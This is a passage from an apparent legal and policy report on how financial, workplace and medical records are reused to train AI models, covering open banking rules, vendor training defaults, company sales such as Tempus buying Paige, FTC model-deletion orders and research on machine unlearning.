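Maarec (2025), a lawyer who compared the CFPB's open banking rule with older financial privacy law, found the rule stricter in some cases on the use, retention and redisclosure of data. But banks challenged the rule in court, and companies do not currently have to follow it. The CFPB announced in August 2025 that it was reconsidering the rule. On October 29, 2025, a federal court in Kentucky stayed the compliance dates (CFPB, *Personal financial data rights*) and barred the bureau from enforcing the rule until it finishes rewriting it (Cooley, *Court Enjoins CFPB’s Open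 Banking Rule Pending New Rulemaking*). That December, the bureau planned to issue an interim rule. By then, the Justice Department had concluded that the bureau could not lawfully request money from the Federal Reserve, its usual source of funds (Orrick, *Joint status report indicates CFPB plans to issue ‘interim’ final Section 1033*, 2025).

In August 2026, the bureau sent a proposed replacement to the White House for review, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026). Such reviews ordinarily take no more than 90 days, but by early December the proposal had apparently still not been published. In the meantime, the 2024 rule "exists on paper, but not in practice", as Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* puts it.

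The limits on secondary use may well survive, because the dispute is mainly about fees. Banks want to charge companies for access to customers' data, which the 2024 rule generally forbids. Berry (2026), in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, reports that experts expect either the banks or the financial technology companies to sue, depending on the fees. Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration* points out that the bureau did not ask directly about secondary use in its 2025 notice, and Consumer Finance Monitor expects the duties on data management to remain in some form.

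Until there is a new rule, the older limits on reuse still apply to records that a bank sends out at a customer's request. The recipient may use the records only for the activity covered by the exception, which here is whatever the customer agreed to. A developer with a broadly worded consent screen can therefore use them in many ways.

### Models trained on payments

Several payment companies have trained large models on their customers' transactions. Stripe processes payments for businesses, Mastercard runs a card network, and Plaid connects apps to people's bank accounts. The table shows what each disclosed when it announced its model.

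| Company | Training data | De-identification | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe, 2025 | Tens of billions of transactions | Not described | Fraud detection, then its other payment products |
| Mastercard, March 2026 | Billions of transactions, with hundreds of billions planned | "We remove all personal data" | Security first, then possibly loyalty programs, personalization and analytics |
| Plaid, April 2026 | Transactions from its network, which covers thousands of financial institutions | "Anonymized" | Recognizing merchants, income, loan payments and fees, and signaling risk |

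None of the three announcements explained how the company de-identified the transactions, or whether the people who made them could opt out.

There is a strong case for pooling this data. Chetlapalli and Yao (2026), in *Building a transaction foundation model to power intelligent finance*, explain that in Plaid's data a single merchant can appear under dozens of names, and the same text can mean different things in different contexts. Plaid's model learns from pairs of transactions. It is trained to place two transactions close together if they look different but mean the same thing, such as two banks' descriptions of a purchase at one bakery, and far apart if they look alike but are different events, such as buying fuel at a gas station and withdrawing cash from the machine inside it. A model trained on only one bank's records would learn that bank's quirks, whereas Plaid's model has to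 learn what the banks' descriptions have in common.

Plaid reports that the model improved its classification of income by 48%, of bank fees by 22% and of loan payments by 14%. Stripe reports a 64% increase in its detection rate for card testing on large businesses. In card testing, criminals try out stolen card numbers to find the ones that still work. Neither company gave its starting rates, so it is hard to tell how large these gains are in practice. Still, a criminal who tests cards at one shop may well soon move to another, and a shop that refused to share its data would be harder to protect. However, Roth and colleagues' simulated banks got most of the benefit of sharing data through federated training, without handing over their records.

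Transaction records can still raise privacy problems after names are removed. Flinter (2026), in *Meet Mastercard's new generative AI model*, gives the example of a wedding ring, an expensive and infrequent purchase that current fraud models often flag by mistake. A model can recognize a purchase as infrequent only if it also has the cardholder's other purchases, so Mastercard's records presumably include a code that links each person's transactions. In Europe, this would make the records pseudonymized, at least in Mastercard's hands. The company also plans to add merchant locations and loyalty program data, which would make a sequence of purchases easier to recognize as a particular person's. The transaction descriptions Plaid trains on are short free text, which can include names, as in a transfer between relatives.

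Cardholders would have trouble opting out even if they knew about these models. Under Regulation P, a person does not become a payment processor's consumer just because their bank hires it. Cardholders get their privacy notice from the bank that issued the card. If the processor removes names and account numbers, it can argue that the regulation no longer protects the records and that an opt-out would not apply to them.

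Purpose is as hard to define here as it was with Foresight. Mastercard now maintains thousands of separate models and hopes that the new one will replace many of them. Plaid wants a single shared model on which it can build each new product with little extra training. That saves a lot of work, but a customer who connected her account to a budgeting app has also helped train the part of the model that signals risk to lenders. Plaid points out that overdraft fees can be a sign of financial strain. Its next model will learn from sequences of transactions, which reveal much more about a person than a single purchase does.

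Finance has one advantage over medicine when a model behaves badly. American lenders may not discriminate by race, sex or age in credit decisions, and they must give reasons when they refuse credit. These duties apply to the decision itself, so they hold whether or not the records contained names and whatever the data agreement permitted. They apply less directly to a fraud system that wrongly blocks one group's cards more often than others'.

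Banks are building such models too. Revolut, a British financial technology company, trained its PRAGMA model on 24 billion events from 111 countries and has reported early results in credit scoring, fraud detection and product recommendations, according to Forrester's *Banks Are Building Private Models, But The Model Is Not The Moat*. Nubank's model is in use in Brazil. Both companies keep their weights private, which Dubach, in *Inside PRAGMA*, calls the right decision for business but the wrong one for science. This protects customers from the danger that ruined the hypothetical hospital deal, at least until the bank is sold, but it also prevents outsiders from testing what the models have memorized. Dubach thinks others could rebuild PRAGMA from the published paper if they had comparable data, so these companies have good reason to guard their records as closely as their weights.

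### The software that holds a company's records

A company's emails, sales records and source code fall outside both HIPAA and Regulation P. If they contain information about staff or customers, general privacy law may apply, and in Europe it does. Otherwise the company relies on its contracts and on trade secret law, which protects information that is valuable because it is secret if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A wholesaler that stores its price list in a sales program whose terms allow training will find it harder to show that it took those steps.

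A business that lets a software vendor train a model on its records may be helping its competitors. If two wholesalers use the same program, the vendor's model could learn from one wholesaler's records which discounts persuade hospitals to switch supplier, then recommend those discounts to the other without reproducing a price list.

These terms got little attention until August 2023, when users noticed that the video meeting company Zoom had given itself broad rights to use customers' content, including for machine learning. Zoom first added a promise not to train on audio, video or chats without consent. After more criticism, it said within days that it would not train AI models on that content at all. Individual consent meant little in such a product, because the person who ran the account could agree to a feature on everyone's behalf, and a guest who objected could only leave the meeting.

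In May 2024 a similar dispute broke out over Slack, a workplace chat service. Slack used customers' data by default to train models that ranked search results and suggested channels and emoji. Only the owner of a company's workspace could opt out, by emailing Slack. Slack replied that these models could not reproduce messages and that it did not train large language models on customer data. If so, the memorization risk was small, and the main complaint was that few customers had known about the training.

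Vendors have since tended to set different training rules for different kinds of account. Figma, a design tool, turned training on by default in 2024 for its cheaper plans and left it off by default for its larger business plans. In August 2025, Anthropic asked its consumer users to choose whether it could train on their chats, with the switch preset to yes, and excluded its business plans. GitHub announced in March 2026 that it would train on what individual subscribers typed into Copilot, its coding assistant, and on the answers they got, unless they opted out. It exempted the business and enterprise plans.

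Large customers get the better default because they have lawyers and can take their business elsewhere. But an employee who pays for a personal plan and uses it at work can allow training on her employer's source code through a setting that her employer never sees. The doctor with a private OpenEvidence account bypassed the hospital in much the same way. A small firm whose staff all use individual plans may have no protection except each person's settings.

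### Changing the terms afterwards

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, warned companies that sell access to AI models that they could break the law by using customers' data in ways they had promised not to. It mentioned business customers as well as consumers. In February it warned that a company might be acting unfairly or deceptively if it began using people's data for AI training and told them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms.

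The second warning rested on a principle the FTC had applied in 2004, when it settled with Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program. The company had promised not to share customers' information, rented it to marketers anyway, and then rewrote its policy to cover data it had already collected. Such warnings are not rules, and they leave a company free to change its terms openly for data it collects from then on. GitHub gave a month's notice, so its change is hard to describe as quiet.

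Private lawsuits have had mixed results at best. In January 2025 a LinkedIn subscriber sued the company, alleging that it had disclosed private messages for AI training, but dropped the case within two weeks, after LinkedIn denied the claim. As in the University of Chicago case, any evidence would have been inside the company. In August 2025 a man sued the transcription service Otter.ai, alleging that it had recorded a meeting he attended and used the recording for training. He had no account, so no setting in the product could have protected him.

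### When the company itself closes

A company that has shut down can no longer enforce its contracts or guard its secrets, and its archive may be one of the few things left to sell. After the energy company Enron collapsed, a federal regulator published the emails of about 150 of its staff, and researchers have trained models on them ever since. Nobody asked the staff or the people who wrote to them for permission. One of these models, trained by Carlini and colleagues, memorized credit card numbers from the emails.

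When a company fails, American law protects its customers' information more than its employees'. In 2000 the FTC sued Toysmart, a bankrupt online toy shop, for trying to sell a customer list that it had promised never to share. Congress later provided for an ombudsman to advise the bankruptcy court when a sale would break a company's privacy policy. That protection covers information that consumers gave to get a product for personal or household use, so it does not extend to staff emails and chats. It also applies only in bankruptcy, and many startups close without filing for it.

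If the developer in the hypothetical deal had failed instead of finding a buyer, its liquidator could have offered its chat archive to AI companies. Engineers had pasted pieces of patients' notes into that archive while looking for bugs. The hospital's data use agreement would have required the developer to destroy the notes, but the liquidator might not have known they were there.

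## Reuse, transfer and deletion after training

A liquidator can delete patients' notes found in a failed developer's chat archive, but model weights trained on those notes are harder to recall. The developer can build a new product on the weights or publish them, a customer can fine-tune them, and another company can buy the developer. Each of these steps gives the model to people who never signed the hospital's agreement.

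### New products and customers' versions

Everalbum, a Californian company, ran a photo storage app called Ever. It also trained face recognition software on its users' photos and sold the software, but not the photos, to businesses under the name Paravision. The users had no contract with those businesses, so only Everalbum's own promises and consumer protection law could restrict the new product.

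The hypothetical hospital also had a purpose clause, but the clause covered only the notes. NHS England could stop Foresight because NHS England held the model's weights.

Fine-tuning for a customer further weakens the control that the hospital whose notes trained the model has over it. Suppose one of the two hundred subscribing hospitals pays the developer to fine-tune the model on its own letters to insurers. The subscriber has agreed only to the developer's terms of service and may not know where the original training notes came from. The hospital that supplied those notes can complain only to the developer, and only if their agreement required the developer to impose the same limits on its customers. The fine-tuned model also reflects the subscriber's records, so a demand to delete it would affect both hospitals.

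### Weights that anyone can download

Paige, a company that spun off from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in 2017, published models trained on the hospital's archive of tissue slides. Its Virchow model was trained on 1.5 million of them, according to Microsoft's model catalog. Paige released the weights under the Apache 2.0 license, which permanently allows anyone to use, change and sell what they download. Paige's *Model card for Virchow* adds terms about responsible use but describes them as "not intended to restrict your rights" under that license. A drug company or an insurer can therefore build on Virchow without asking Paige or the hospital.

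Paige set stricter terms for the next version, Virchow2, which was trained on 3.1 million of the hospital's slides. Anyone who wants the weights must share their contact details and accept a license for non-commercial academic research.

Neither model is likely to reproduce a patient's slide, because both turn images into lists of numbers for other software to use. Membership inference is a more plausible danger. Tonekaboni and colleagues imagine a researcher using a known patient's slide to find out whether that patient was in the breast cancer cohort used to train a public model.

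A contract cannot control everyone who downloads a model. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court that later ruled on the University of Chicago case held the buyer of a telephone directory on CD to the license terms in the box. But it observed that contracts generally affect only their parties and "strangers may do as they please", so the terms would not affect someone who found a copy on the street.

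Any promises Paige made to the hospital bind Paige, and the license for Virchow2 binds a researcher who clicks to accept it. If she gives a copy of the model to a colleague who never sees the terms, he has not agreed to them. Copyright applies to everyone, so it could still restrict him, but it protects human authorship, and it is unsettled whether weights calculated by software qualify. Trade secret law can apply to people who knowingly take leaked weights, but not once the owner has published them. Laws that apply to everyone, such as medical device rules and, in Europe, personal data rules, still cover what he does with the model.

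Even people who accept a license may not know what it covers. In *Clarification for Incremental Weights Only*, a Virchow2 user asked whether researchers could publish only the differences between the original weights and a fine-tuned version. Anyone with the original weights could add the differences to them and recreate the fine-tuned model. The license forbids sharing modified versions, but it isn't obvious that a file of differences counts as a modified version.

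### The sale of Paige

Paige first got access to the slides through an exclusive deal covering an archive of 25 million, as ProPublica's *Sloan Kettering's Cozy Deal With Start-Up Paige.AI Ignites New Uproar* reported in 2018. In return, the hospital received about 9% of the company. An ethics board had approved the project. Between 30% and 40% of the hospital's patients typically did not consent to sharing, and the hospital planned to include their images and notes after removing personal health information. Staff pathologists objected, partly because patients did not know that a company would profit from their data.

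Memorial Sloan Kettering answered that the glass slides would never leave its possession, and that Paige would receive only digital images and diagnostic data without patient identifiers. This protected the original slides, but a developer can train a model without them.

On August 22, 2025, Tempus, an American company that sells cancer tests and licenses medical data, bought Paige for $81.25 million, mostly in stock (Tempus, 2025). The announcement stressed Paige's dataset of almost 7 million digitized slides with clinical data, which Tempus's chief executive, Eric Lefkofsky, wanted to use for "the largest foundation model that's ever been built in oncology". Fierce Healthcare's *Tempus claims AI pathology developer Paige in $81M deal* describes the slides and clinical data as licensed from the cancer center, and reports that Tempus was already planning a cancer model in a $200 million collaboration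 with the drug company AstraZeneca and Pathos AI.

Little is public about the hospital's continuing rights. A month before the sale, Paige was still advertising "exclusive access" to millions of slides. The hospital has mentioned research funding for its pathology department and an ownership share. Tempus bought all of Paige's shares, so any stake the hospital still had became a share of the sale price. That may not have been worth much. Investors had put in more than $220 million by 2021, and MedTech Dive calculated that Tempus paid less than 40% of Paige's disclosed funding.

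A quarterly report from Tempus (2026) gives the deal's final value as $101.5 million and attributes the excess over Paige's net assets mainly to its staff and "expected growth in the Company's dataset". The note on the purchase does not mention the hospital or value its license separately. None of these accounts explains whether the hospital had to approve the sale, whether Tempus may train its own models on the slides, or whether the hospital could end the license and have models deleted. The hospital may have negotiated strong rights on all three points, but its patients cannot find out from these documents.

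Tempus bought the company that held the license rather than the license itself. In a 2013 dispute between Meso Scale Diagnostics and Roche, a Delaware court held that a merger in which the acquired company survives as a subsidiary does not generally transfer its contracts. A clause that only forbids a developer to "assign" its agreement may therefore not apply when someone buys the developer. The hospital needs a change-of-control clause that lets it refuse a new owner or end the license. Without one, the developer in the hypothetical deal must still keep its promises after the sale, but its new owner, the insurance software company, has made no promises to the hospital.

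State law sometimes gives patients a claim against a company that buys their data. Tempus also bought Ambry Genetics, a genetic testing company, in February 2025, and several of Ambry's customers sued. HIPAA Journal reports that a federal court in Illinois combined their cases in April 2026. According to Proskauer's *Recent Class Actions Expose Data Privacy Risk in Acquisitions in Healthcare*, the plaintiffs allege that Tempus bought Ambry partly to train AI on its customers' genetic data and license that data to others, without their consent. Illinois law forbids disclosing genetic information without written consent and sets damages of $2,500 for a negligent violation and $15,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Alston & Bird, a law firm, says the main issues are whether a buyer needs new authorization from each person and whether anyone can truly de-identify genetic data. If the plaintiffs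 win, companies that buy genetic data will have to get consent first, but the ruling would not help patients whose ordinary clinical notes were used to train a model.

### Withdrawn consent and deletion orders

Tonekaboni and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital where patients agreed to medical research and their records were later used to train a commercial model. Some patients withdraw consent after their records have already shaped the weights. Under HIPAA, a patient can revoke an authorization in writing, but this does not undo what the hospital did while relying on it. Under GDPR, withdrawing consent likewise does not make earlier processing unlawful. GDPR also gives people a right to erasure, which could apply to a model if its weights still hold their personal data.

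Regulators can go further if a company obtained the data unlawfully. The European Data Protection Board's 2024 opinion lists erasing the model among the measures available to national regulators. In the United States, the FTC has ordered companies to destroy models as well as data, a remedy that lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement.

| Company and year | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to destroy |
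|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Collecting Facebook users' data by deception | The data, and any algorithms or equations that came from it even in part |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Misleading users about face recognition and keeping photos after they closed their accounts | Those photos, face data used without consent, and models built with either |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers), 2022 | Collecting children's data through a diet app without their parents' consent | The data and models built with it |
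| Ring, 2023 | Letting staff watch customers' private videos, and training on them without consent | Data, models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves | The images and algorithms built with them, which it also had to tell third parties to delete |

Mintz (2024), a law firm, notes that the Everalbum settlement gave the company 90 days to delete models developed "in whole or in part" with the data. The words "in part" matter because developers usually mix data from many places. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that the FTC targets models because they are products of their training data, so a company that deletes only the data keeps much of what it gained.

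The FTC checked compliance mainly by making companies report on themselves. Everalbum and WW had to confirm in writing that they had destroyed the data and models. Orders of this kind also require compliance reports under penalty of perjury and let the FTC demand records and interview staff. A company that lies risks heavy penalties. But neither order required an outsider to test the company's remaining models, and an FTC lawyer cannot tell by examining a new model whether engineers built it from the old weights.

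*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a law article, describes how the remedy has spread beyond unlawfully collected data. In the Rite Aid case, for example, the main complaint was about how the company's system treated people, including more false matches in Black and Asian neighborhoods. But the FTC may be losing interest in the remedy. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reports that in March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador described such deletions as "the more extreme measures", although he kept all options open. The hypothetical hospital should not count on the FTC in any case, because its developer obtained the notes lawfully and the agency would probably need a broken promise or a misleading statement to act.

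### Taking one patient out of a model

Suppose the beekeeper withdraws and the developer agrees to remove the influence of her notes from the model. The most reliable method is to repeat the fine-tuning without them, but the developer would need the other patients' notes, which it had to destroy after three years under the return-or-destroy clause in the hospital's agreement. It can use this method only if the hospital supplies those notes again.

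A developer can prepare for withdrawals by training in separable parts. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues split the training data into parts, trained a separate model on each, and combined the models' predictions. When someone withdraws, the developer retrains only the model that used her data. With the invented hospital's million patients in 20 parts, one withdrawal means redoing a twentieth of the work. If n patients withdraw at once, the expected number of parts to redo is

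20 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

One way to make deletion faster is to split the training data into 20 parts, train a separate model on each, and retrain only the models whose parts held the deleted records. If each patient's records are assigned to one part at random, deleting ten patients means retraining about eight models, and deleting a hundred means retraining nearly all 20. The method made removal 4.6 times faster than full retraining on a set of shopping records, but only 1.4 times faster on a large image collection. Each model also learns from less data, which tends to make it less accurate, and running 20 language models for every suggestion would be expensive.

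*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model in which each data owner trains a separate module on its own records. If an owner leaves, its module can be switched off without retraining the rest. This design may suit a hospital that leaves a partnership better than a patient who withdraws, because the modules are divided by data owner rather than by patient.

In approximate unlearning, the developer trains the finished model a little more, adjusting the weights to make the beekeeper's note less probable while also training on other notes as usual to preserve the model's skills. This takes far less computation than retraining from scratch, but the developer needs a copy of the note it wants to remove. It is also hard to tell whether the information is gone or the model has only stopped producing it.

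### Whether unlearned content returns

Researchers test whether unlearning has removed information from a model by fine-tuning the model again. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made image classifiers unlearn particular training images, which lowered accuracy on those images to about 50%. They then fine-tuned the classifiers on only the rest of the training data, and accuracy on the unlearned images rose to nearly 100%. A classifier trained from scratch without those images stayed at about 50% after the same fine-tuning, so the unlearned classifiers must have kept information about them.

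Language models have the same weakness. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2025), Hu, Fu and colleagues took a model that had unlearned the text of the Harry Potter books and fine-tuned it on general encyclopedia information about the series, after which it reproduced memorized passages word for word. By analogy, the company that bought the hypothetical developer might unintentionally bring back the beekeeper's note by fine-tuning on ordinary records of her disorder, even though it never had the note.

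*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, by Deeb and Roger, tested unlearning on facts that cannot be guessed from one another. After unlearning, they retrained the models on some of the facts and tested them on the others. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on facts learned in pretraining. Facts learned in later fine-tuning seemed easier to remove permanently. This is mildly encouraging for hospital notes, which a developer would normally add by fine-tuning.

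Stronger methods exist, but they require more resources. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a partly scrambled copy of a model, trained on the outputs of its unlearned version, learns that version's behavior without most of its hidden knowledge. At the method's strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as a fully retrained one, but producing it still took 60–80% of the computing power of full retraining. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, steered what a small model learned about biology into designated weights during training and then erased those weights. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as after a standard unlearning method.

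None of these experiments used patients' records, and most removed a whole topic instead of one person's note. They still give a hospital good reason not to accept a developer's word that it has "unlearned" a patient. The hospital could ask the developer to fine-tune the model on unrelated notes, test it for the patient's notes, and compare the results with those for notes the model never trained on. Tonekaboni and colleagues recommend unlearning only "where feasible". They add that output filters do not remove memorized information from the weights, and that people may get around the filters with repeated queries.

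### Who pays for deletion

Deletion deters misuse because it takes away what the company gained. A fine may be much smaller than the model's value, so a company that expects to keep the model can treat the fine as a cost of business. Everalbum paid no fine, so losing its models was the main penalty, and even that may not have hurt much. The company told reporters that it had released a new face recognition model, trained without Ever users' data, four months before the settlement. A deletion order does little to punish a developer that has already replaced the model, but it could close a startup with only one product.

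Destroying a model also affects the developer's customers. If a regulator ordered the hypothetical developer to destroy its model, two hundred hospitals would lose their drafting software. That would be inconvenient, but losing an alarm for kidney injury could harm patients who had nothing to do with the deal. The people whose records the developer misused might gain little from a sudden shutdown if the model leaks nothing about them.

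A regulator could reduce this cost without giving up the penalty. It could stop new sales at once, take the developer's profits, and give existing customers a few months to switch before the developer destroys the weights. A model that reveals patients' names should go offline immediately. Someone outside the company would need to monitor the developer during the delay, because it could use those months to train a replacement on the old model's outputs.

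Deletion is least effective when the weights are already public. A deletion order would remove the publisher's copy and perhaps the download page, and could require the publisher to write to everyone who had left contact details. But people who downloaded Virchow, for example, under its open license could keep their copies and continue selling products built on them.
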